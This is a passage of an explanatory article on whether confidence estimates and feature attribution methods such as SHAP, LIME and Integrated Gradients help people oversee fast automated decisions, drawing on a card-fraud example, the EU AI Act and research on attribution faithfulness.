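# Confidence Scores and Feature Attributions as Aids to Human Oversight of Fast Automated Decisions

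## Automated decisions too fast to review, and two kinds of explanation

Automated decision systems block card payments, score loan applicants, rank emergency calls and flag benefit claims, often faster than a person could read the case. Law and company policy still often assign a person, the overseer, to notice and correct wrong decisions. Developers commonly offer the overseer two aids. A confidence estimate is a number indicating how likely an output is to be right. A feature attribution is a list or heatmap meant to show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Both are supposed to help at machine speed, when decisions are made too fast for anyone to consider each one before it takes effect.

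A card payment makes a simple illustration, with invented figures. A customer pays online, a fraud model scores the transaction within milliseconds, and the bank declines it. An analyst who opens the case might see a fraud score of 0.87 and this list:

| Part of the input | Share in the score |
|---|---|
| Starting value (the model's average score) | 0.05 |
| Merchant in a country new to this card | +0.38 |
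| Amount nine times the card's usual | +0.29 |
| Third attempt in two minutes | +0.21 |
| Phone the customer has used before | −0.06 |
| Fraud score | 0.87 |

The score is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud, so it also serves as the confidence estimate for the decision to decline. If such estimates match outcomes, 87 of every 100 payments with this score are fraudulent, and the bank wrongly declines the other 13. The shares come from a further calculation on the model, using a method such as SHAP, and show that the unfamiliar country raised this score more than any other factor. The country may still be poor evidence of fraud. For example, the bank may have a travel notice on file that the model did not receive. The list helps the analyst if it prompts her to look for that notice first.

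### The arithmetic of speed

Suppose the system makes 100 decisions a second and the analyst needs five seconds to read a case. The system makes 500 decisions in that time, so she never sees 499 of every 500. Over an eight-hour shift without a pause, the system makes 2.88 million decisions and she reads 5,760. In general, if a system makes *r* decisions a second, a person needs *t* seconds per case, and *rt* is greater than one, that person can see at most 1/(*rt*) of the decisions.

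Five seconds is a short but plausible time for a review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes content moderators who must judge flagged posts within seconds. It also points out that review time depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an infraction.

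If one decision in a hundred is wrong, the shift contains 28,800 errors. An analyst who reviews cases at random will see about 58 of them, and will correct that many only if she recognises every one. An aid could help her read faster or change which cases she sees. If a list cut her reading time to one second per case, she would see about 288 errors per shift. If a confidence estimate ranked every wrong decision above every right one, all 5,760 cases she has time to review would be errors, a hundred times as many as with random selection, though 23,040 errors would still go unreviewed. No real estimate ranks that well, but choosing the cases still has much more room to help than speeding up the reading.

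Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, conclude that autonomous systems act faster than people can react and that direct supervision has become impossible. This is true of individual decisions at this speed, but people can still watch, stop and inspect the system as a whole.

### Before, during and after

A person can act on an automated decision at three times. Before it takes effect, she can approve or refuse it while the payment is held. While the system runs, she can monitor and interrupt it, for instance by pausing the model when the share of declined payments suddenly triples. Afterwards, she can audit a sample of the previous day's decisions, refund the customers the bank wronged and have the model changed.

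The aids serve different purposes at each point. Someone approving decisions needs an aid she can use in the seconds available for each case. Someone monitoring a dashboard reads very few individual cases, so a list of weighted features for one payment is of little use to her, although a drift in the system's average confidence might be useful. An auditor has more time per case but may still have too many cases to review. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. At 100 decisions a second, that is ten cases a second, which would keep 50 analysts continuously busy if each case took five seconds.

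The EDPS warns that sampling may also find an error only after it has caused harm, and that people whose cases are not sampled may never learn of errors in theirs. Its 2025 paper therefore concentrates on real-time oversight, when an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. At machine speed, this leaves less time than a reviewer needs to read the case.

Writers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to distinguish them by the human's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. An older scale of automation levels treats a computer that acts if the human approves as only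 slightly less automated than one that gives the human a limited time to veto. For Baum and Laux, the human's role in the two cases differs in kind, because if she does nothing, the first computer does not act and the second does.

They also divide the on-the-loop position by time. A synchronous overseer can intervene before an individual output takes effect, even if she reviews decisions in batches and hours pass. An asynchronous overseer reviews logs and can only change how the system behaves later. An anticipatory overseer sets limits in advance and revises them based on results. Anticipatory oversight matters for systems such as automatic emergency braking, where the car brakes too quickly for anyone to correct it live, but a person can adjust the sensitivity that governs when it brakes. The bank's equivalent is choosing the score above which it declines a payment.

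Baum and Laux dispute that a gate is safer because a human must approve every decision. A person who clicks "approve" each time without real judgement is not an overseer in their sense, which requires someone who is prepared for the task and able to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate provides no oversight at all when a person approves decisions as a matter of routine. This conceptual argument doesn't show how often approvers stop judging, but it does rule out counting approvals as proof that oversight took place. The arithmetic above gives a practical reason to doubt such proof as well, because an approver who keeps pace with 100 payments a second cannot be reading them.

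### Terms, and what the evidence has to show

Seven terms recur in research on the two aids. The examples continue the card payment.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence estimate | A number that indicates how likely an output is to be right | "Fraud, 87%" |
| Feature attribution | A list or heatmap that gives each part of an input a share in the output | "New country, +0.38" |
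| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation represents what the model did with this input | The list puts the new country first, and the country did drive the score |
| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation looks to a person, faithful or not | The new country looks like a sensible reason, but the model reacted to the hour of the payment |
| Overreliance | Accepting an output that is wrong | The analyst upholds the block on a holidaymaker's genuine payment |
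| Underreliance | Rejecting an output that is right | The analyst releases a thief's payment |
| Automation bias | A tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence | The analyst reads the travel notice and upholds the block anyway |

Overreliance occurs in a particular case, while automation bias is a disposition that makes it more likely. Overreliance can occur without automation bias, since an analyst may weigh everything she has carefully and still accept a wrong output. A high rate of agreement with a system does not prove either one. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. The rate could be that high because the system was excellent or because the officers were inattentive, and only a comparison with the cases in which the system was wrong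 could distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can make that comparison in experiments, because they decide which outputs are wrong. The same EDPS paper describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect. This happened even to experienced radiologists, which suggests that expertise alone may not prevent automation bias.

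Anyone who offers an overseer one of these aids should be able to say whether the explanation is true of the model, whether a person can use it, and whether the overseer can use it in the time she has. An explanation that passes one of these tests may still fail the next. An attribution may represent the model perfectly but name a variable that no analyst can check. Another may help a clinician who studies it for two minutes but not a fraud analyst who has five seconds. The worst combination is an explanation that is quick to read, plausible and unfaithful to the model, since it can persuade the overseer to accept an error she would otherwise have caught. For a confidence estimate, the first test is whether the stated probabilities match how often the system is right.

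### What European law and the EDPS ask for

The EU's AI Act gives these questions legal weight. Its Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets it out in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The system must enable its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

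- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available"
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The article cites interpretation tools as an example of what helps, but does not require a provider to supply a confidence estimate or a feature attribution. It also sets no minimum time for review and no rate at which overseers must catch errors, so much depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration,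 border control and asylum.

Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a human was present in the decision process, a test that a perfunctory approver can satisfy, whereas Article 14 requires the human to be effective. They add that the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so having a person act on the score later does not necessarily exempt the process from Article 22.

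As of December 2026, Article 14 is law but does not yet apply. Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

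Even then, Article 14 would probably not apply to the bank in the example. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, a system whose primary purpose is fraud detection does not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists other fast or high-volume uses that do, such as consumer credit scoring and the ranking of emergency calls by urgency. It also lists software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, because a flag can delay or stop a person's benefits.

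The EDPS's 2025 paper, which offers no legal interpretation, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers flawed, including that transparency and explainable AI improve it. The EDPS argues that explanation tools mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a model is unreliable in an unusual case, which is when an overseer matters most. A coherent explanation can even make a flawed model seem more credible. In support, the paper cites an experiment on 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, whose choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily read explanation.

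Yet the same paper recommends that decisions be explainable and that systems show confidence scores to help operators judge reliability. The two positions are compatible if explanations help under some conditions and mislead under others, and the paper cites research on both sides. Its case for confidence scores is weaker and is more a recommendation than a finding. It does note that a score achieves little by itself, because a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers have built in a rule that stops it or hands the case to a person.

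The EDPS puts some of this into practice in its 2026 checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. It asks that outputs appear with confidence scores, which it defines as measures of the "certainty or reliability" of a prediction. The definition combines two different properties, since a model can be certain and unreliable at once. The EDPS also asks for realistic timeframes, a maximum workload per shift and a measurement of operators' average reaction time, but it doesn't say what reaction time would be acceptable. It proposes that institutions regularly plant simulated anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. An institution could run these exercises with and without the scores on screen to find out whether the scores help its staff.

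## How feature attributions are computed and what mathematics says they cannot show

Common methods of calculating the shares on the fraud analyst's screen can give different results for the same payment. The four best known are the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. Each takes a model *f*, which turns an input *x* into a score, and returns one number for each feature (part of the input). All but the plain gradient compare the case with a baseline, a reference input (or set of inputs) meant to represent an unremarkable case or an absence of information. Changing the baseline can change the shares for the same model and payment.

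### Gradients, at one point and along a line

The gradient of a score with respect to feature *i*, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a neural network, standard software computes the gradients for all features in one backward pass. Developers often multiply each gradient by the feature's value, because in a linear model that product is what the feature adds to the score. The gradient has no baseline, but multiplying it by the feature's value amounts to using a baseline of zero.

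A gradient measures only how the score responds to small changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a score that rises in step with a feature from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature receives an attribution of zero, although it accounts for the entire rise. If a fraud score stopped rising once a payment exceeded some amount, the gradient would attribute none of the score to the size of any payment above that amount.

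Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, measures the slope all the way from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

A program computes it by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the input, recording the gradient at evenly spaced points, averaging those gradients, and multiplying the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. If the baseline is 0 in the example with the flat stretch, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its share is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

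Under mild smoothness conditions, the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the sum within 5% of that total. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is not close enough.

The baseline appears in the formula twice, as the start of the line and in the multiplier, so a feature whose value equals its baseline value always gets a share of zero. If the baseline is a black image, as is common in object recognition, every black pixel gets a share of zero, even when the model recognises the picture by its dark areas. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, but a card payment has no obvious equivalent of a black image.

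They defended the method with axioms, meaning properties that any good attribution should have, because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty attribution from a faulty model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. The paper gives four sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods. These results do not establish whether a person can draw correct conclusions from the method's output, which the impossibility theorems below address.

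### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box and needs no gradients. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts switched off, and run the model on every copy.
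3. Give each copy *z* a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model *g*, with at most *K* parts, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.
5. Report the coefficients of *g* as the shares.

The second step has an implicit baseline, which is whatever replaces a part that is switched off. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues paint the patch grey. For a payment, the designer has to decide how to represent a missing country or amount. The designer also sets σ, which determines how far "nearby" extends.

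Because LIME draws its copies at random, a second run on the same case can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model bends sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well *g* matches *f* on the copies and showing the user the result, which would give an analyst some warning about a bad list.

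### SHAP and a worked example

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their values in the case one at a time. Record how much the score moves when feature *i* switches. Repeat this for every possible order of the features and average the movements. As a formula, with *d* features:

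φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. Here v(S) is the score when the features in *S* take their values from the case and the rest take theirs from the baseline. The baseline is usually a background set of past cases, and v(S) is the average score over them.

Suppose a fraud score is 10 + 30a + 20b + 40ab, where *a* is 1 if the merchant's country is new to the card and *b* is 1 if the amount is unusually large. The payment under review has both features, and the baseline has neither.

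| Features switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| New country (*a*) | 40 |
| Large amount (*b*) | 30 |
| Both | 100 |

If *a* switches first, it adds 30 and *b* then adds 60. If *b* switches first, it adds 20 and *a* then adds 70. The averages are 50 for *a* and 40 for *b*. These add up to 90, the difference between the payment's score of 100 and the baseline's 10, so the list is complete.

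Now suppose the analyst finds a travel notice that explains the new country. Setting *a* to zero lowers the score from 100 to 30, a fall of 70, although the country's attribution was only 50. Removing *b* instead would lower the score by 60. Each fall exceeds the feature's attribution because the term 40ab adds 40 points only when both features are present. SHAP assigns half of those points to each feature, but removing either one removes all 40.

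Because the interaction is split evenly, the attributions don't show that it exists. A second model, 10 + 50a + 40b, gives this payment the same score of 100 and the same shares of 50 and 40. Once the country is explained, the second model's score falls only to 50. If the bank declines payments that score above 40, the travel notice clears the payment under the first model but leaves it blocked under the second, even though the analyst would see the same list for both.

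On the first model, the other methods divide the points as follows:

| Method | Share of *a* | Share of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the case | 70 | 60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 40 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 50 | 40 |
| LIME, almost all weight close to the case | nearly 70 | nearly 60 |
| SHAP | 50 | 40 |

In this example, the gradient matches the effect of removing one feature only because the score is linear in each of *a* and *b* when the other is fixed. LIME's result moves between the two answers as the designer changes σ. Each method correctly computes the quantity it is defined to measure.

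The baseline matters as much as the method. If the bank compares the payment with one by a customer who regularly spends large amounts at home, so that *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, SHAP assigns 70 to the country and nothing to the amount. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, used SHAP to explain one transaction in models trained on real card transactions, first against a background of only normal transactions and then against only fraudulent ones. The explanations of logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision trees stayed fairly consistent, while those of random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks depended more on the background. They found no obvious reference point for fraud.

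SHAP also needs values for the features that are switched off, and its versions differ in how they choose them. The more common version, called marginal or interventional, takes the values from background cases without checking that they fit the features that remain. It may therefore score a payment that could never occur, such as a purchase in a shop that had not yet opened. A conditional version takes values only from cases that resemble the payment in the remaining features, but it has to estimate which combinations are likely. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only if the features are statistically independent, which the features of a payment rarely are.

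Impossible combinations of feature values can badly distort a list of attributions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose data all lie on a ring. The score depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring because the model's behaviour off the ring, where no real cases lie, cancels it out. An auditor who averaged the SHAP values over all real cases would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the feature. The paper proves that such a conclusion is safe if the auditor first shuffles each column of the data separately and computes the SHAP values on the shuffled table. This method makes audits of the whole model safer, but it does not correct the list attached to a single payment.

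### What an explanation costs to compute

Integrated Gradients takes at most a few hundred gradient calculations for many networks, though Sundararajan and colleagues used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Exact SHAP values take far more computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. With 24 features there are 16.8 million combinations, and scoring each against 600 background cases would take about ten billion model runs for one payment.

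Programs therefore sample the combinations. The most popular sampling method, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, no one had established a bound on how far its estimates can be from the true SHAP values. A developer can compare runs with different numbers of samples, but that checks only whether the estimate has stopped changing much. For decision trees and ensembles of them, TreeSHAP avoids this sampling by using the structure of the trees, and it is usually much faster.

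Psychoula and colleagues timed LIME and a general-purpose form of SHAP for real-time fraud detection. They trained eight kinds of model on a public set of card transactions, of which 3.49% were fraudulent, using 24 of its 433 features. On a server with one graphics card, a single explanation took the following number of seconds:

| Model | SHAP, 600 background cases | SHAP, 4,000 background cases | LIME |
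|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.78 | 26.38 | 4.43 |
| Neural network | 6.34 | 33.78 | 4.44 |
| Random forest | 22.66 | 221.74 | 4.55 |
| Gradient boosting | 119.98 | 241.80 | 5.19 |

LIME took four to five seconds whatever the model, but it was not very reliable. The data contained many categories, such as card type and email domain, and LIME's simplified model often gave a score quite different from the real one. SHAP generally becomes more reliable as the number of background cases grows, but it also becomes slower. Psychoula and colleagues judged SHAP with 600 background cases to be one of the best compromises between reliability and speed. They described its running time as close to LIME's, which in their own figures is true only for the simpler models. SHAP took five times as long as LIME for the random forest and 23 times as long for gradient boosting.

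All these times are far too long for a payment that the bank must accept or decline within milliseconds. They are more practical if the system explains only the payments that a person will open. In an eight-hour shift, one such server could produce about 6,300 LIME explanations of a random forest, slightly more than the 5,760 cases the analyst can read at five seconds each. With SHAP and gradient boosting it could produce 240, so the bank would need 24 servers to keep up with one analyst. The hardware dates from 2021 or earlier, and TreeSHAP would shorten the times for the tree models considerably, but the system would still have to choose the cases before explaining them.

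### The impossibility theorems

An analyst who reads "new country, +0.38" is likely to infer something about what the model would do with a slightly different payment. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked when such inferences are justified. Their results apply to any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the score of the case minus the average score of the baseline.
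- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature receives the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both, while the plain gradient and LIME do not.

The theorems also make two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its value in the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of variation that interests the user. Second, whatever the score does near the case, the set of models that the user considers possible must include models that behave the same way there and continue elsewhere in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

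The user's task takes the form of a hypothesis test. She has two hypotheses about how the score responds to one feature near the case, for instance that it rises with the feature or that it falls. She sees the attribution and nothing else, and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is her chance of rightly keeping it, and sensitivity is her chance of rightly rejecting it, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis in question. The main theorem is:

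specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit without any attribution, since its specificity and sensitivity are both one half, so no way of reading the attribution can do better than a coin toss.

Two single-feature models, f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t², show why. Both give a score of 0 at the baseline, t = 0, and 1 at the input, t = 1. With only one feature, completeness requires its share to equal the whole difference, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients return 1 for both models. Yet if the input rises from 1 to 1.1, *f* rises to 1.1 and *g* falls to 0.88. A user who predicts a fall with probability *p* whenever she sees a share of 1 is right about *g* with probability *p* and about *f* with probability 1 − *p*, so the two probabilities always sum to 1.

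The general proof constructs such pairs by keeping any chosen behaviour of the score near the case fixed and attaching a straight line to the function outside that range. Changing the line's slope changes the average score over the baseline, so completeness forces the feature's share to change too, even though the function near the case stays the same. With the right slope, the feature can receive any share. A positive share therefore does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the score, and a share of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on overall survival, but under the theorem such values do not guarantee this.

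#### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a bank's model may be far from it. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to expect trouble in ordinary cases too. They prove that for simple one-feature curves of the form ax^n − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the share disagrees with the sign of the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time under certain baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

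The problem disappears if the model is linear, because all these methods then recover its behaviour exactly. A user who knows enough else about the model may also be able to rule out the misleading alternatives, but a limit on how steeply the score can change is not enough alone. The plain gradient is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, so it distinguishes them. It is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and how small they must be depends on how sharply the function bends.

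The proof covers features that vary continuously, such as the amount, but not yes-or-no features such as "phone used before". Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem is also about changes near the case, while the fraud analyst may want to know how the output would change if a feature went back to its baseline value. With a single feature, a complete attribution gives that change exactly. With several, a separate problem, interaction between features, can make it wrong, as in the worked example, where the list gave 50 and the true change was 70.

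### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. In the worked example, one extra run is enough. With *a* set to zero and *b* unchanged, the model returns 30. The analyst learns that the travel notice would bring the payment below the bank's limit, which she could not have learned from the list of shares.

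Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the score ever rises by at least ε when a feature increases by up to δ, and the score can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature. The test draws *n* random values from the range and reports an effect if any of them raises the score. It never reports an effect where there is none, and its sensitivity is

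1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a 1% rise in the score and a change of up to 5% in the feature, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. They also prove that no method that treats the model as a black box can do much better in the worst case.

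Whether there is time for this during a live decision depends on how many runs the question needs. If one run of the fraud model takes a millisecond, five runs could finish while the bank holds the payment, but 20,000 in sequence would take 20 seconds. Testing ten features separately on every payment, with five runs each, would raise the load from 100 model runs a second to 5,100. That is a heavy load but feasible for a small model, although testing features separately would miss effects that appear only when two features change together. For cases that a person opens, the number of runs is hardly an obstacle, since Ribeiro and colleagues already used 5,000 for a LIME explanation.

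Someone also has to know the question in advance, which is the harder requirement. An analyst with five seconds has no time to formulate one, so the bank would have to program the likely questions beforehand and show her the answers, for example "score if the country were familiar: 30". The formula also needs a known limit *L* on how steeply the score can change. Tree models have no such limit because their scores jump, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Running the model on a specific altered payment still gives the exact score for that payment, but the answer describes only the model. If the altered payment resembles nothing in the training data, its score may be a poor indicator of fraud.

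### Replies and later theory

One reply to the theorems is that an attribution can be useful without supporting a firm conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The researchers confirmed their suspicion by checking the training data, where 99% of the examples containing the word came from the atheism group. A developer or an auditor has time for such a check, but an analyst at a live queue usually does not, so this reply is weakest for fast decisions.

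Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the axioms too restrictive. They study methods that satisfy completeness for a fixed baseline, a slightly stronger form of linearity, and the rule that a feature with no effect receives no share. They prove that such a method must return the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is small whenever the model is nearly linear. In the worked example, the gradient parts are 70 and 60, and the interaction adds a remainder of −20 to each share. They propose defining attributions for very simple functions first and building up from those, keeping only the linearity axiom. This gives designers more freedom, but it does not show that users would draw better conclusions.

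*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if, given what the user already knows about the type of model, it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the score alone would have left possible. This is a weaker requirement than correctly answering a particular question, but SHAP still fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients fail it for differentiable functions in general. SHAP becomes informative when the trees' depth is limited, and gradients become informative when the function's slope is bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast.

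Günther and colleagues also show that any finite number of explanations can be as uninformative as one, so an analyst who reads thousands of them has no guarantee of learning how a complex model behaves. They show that the same limit applies to fast approximations, because an estimate cannot contain information that the exact value lacks. Better algorithms can therefore make SHAP faster to compute without removing this problem.

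The positive results offer only limited reassurance for fraud detection. Every real tree model has some limit on its depth, but the proof for SHAP requires a sample of more than 2^K cases, where *K* is the depth. For a depth of 3, that means more than 8 cases. The gradient boosting model that Psychoula and colleagues used combined 100 trees of depth up to 12, and a single tree that reproduced it could be hundreds of levels deep. The positive results also require the user to know that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues recommend supplying such information with the explanation, and regard informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

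Retraining a bank's model can change which features rank as most important. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when some features are strongly correlated, no overall ranking of features, averaged across many cases, can reflect each model, stay the same from one training run to the next, and place every feature in order all at once. Two equally good models may rank the correlated features in opposite orders, so a single fixed ranking must misrepresent one of them. In their example of a credit model, income may be the leading factor after one training run and the ratio of debt to income after another, even though only the random seed changed. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

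Their solution is to average the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and report features as tied when the average cannot separate them. This suits a periodic audit, but it multiplies the computation required. The result also describes the group of models, whereas a single model declined the payment the analyst is reviewing. The theorem is a reason not to read much into a change in a model's leading factors after retraining, though it does not apply to the list of factors for a single payment.

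The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that users of an attribution method with both completeness and linearity may still have to guess how the model behaves. Caraker and colleagues, like Sarpong and Commey, describe the result as if it showed that desirable properties of attributions cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity at the same time.

The main contribution of Sarpong and Commey is a taxonomy of additive attribution methods, those that divide a score into shares. They classify the methods by five choices that users rarely see:

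| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the case is compared with | Integrated Gradients |
| Path | The route from the reference to the case | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered cases count as nearby | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the layers of a network | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

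They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct until someone has specified these choices. Finding out how often methods disagree in practice requires tests on models. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who report attributions. A fraud analyst could not work through ten items in five seconds, but the bank could settle most of them when it designs the screen. It could also print the reference beside each share, for instance "new country, +0.38 compared with this customer's usual payments".

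## Tests of whether an attribution is faithful to the model

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained model, so researchers test for effects that should follow if an attribution is faithful. For example, if an attribution lists an unfamiliar country as a main reason for a high fraud score, replacing it with a familiar one should lower the score. Randomizing the model's learned parameters should also change the attribution. Each test relies on its own assumptions, and the same attribution can do well on one test and badly on another.

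### Scrambling the model

The least demanding test checks whether an attribution depends on the model's training at all. A researcher computes a heatmap from a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the two heatmaps look alike, the original cannot reflect what the trained network learned. A variant compares the trained network's heatmap with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. Researchers measure the similarity with rank correlations or an image-similarity index, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

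Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced these "sanity checks" in 2018. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for image networks, failed both versions, while the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients passed. Passing proves little, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still run the check, but with more reservations than in 2018. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of an image network. It acknowledges "important shortcomings" in tests that randomise layers starting from the output end, and uses the result only alongside other evidence.

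### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion tests check how an attribution ranks the features. The program removes features from the input one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's score at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. The area under each score curve summarises the result. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues proposed this pair of tests for images in 2018, and it remains a common measure of faithfulness.

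*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) adapted the tests to 30 series of sales figures. Masking the parts of the input that a SHAP-based method ranked highest worsened the forecast far faster than masking parts at random, and restoring them improved it faster. Both differences were statistically significant with each of five random seeds. The ranking is therefore informative, but random order is a weak baseline. A ranking that puts one strong feature first and orders the rest arbitrarily could also beat it. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), heatmaps from a completely randomised network scored slightly better on deletion than random noise, apparently because the architecture alone has some influence on the heatmap. A small lead over chance may therefore not reflect anything the model learned.

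The result also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour, while other researchers use a blur, and these choices can produce different curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such settings affect the scores.

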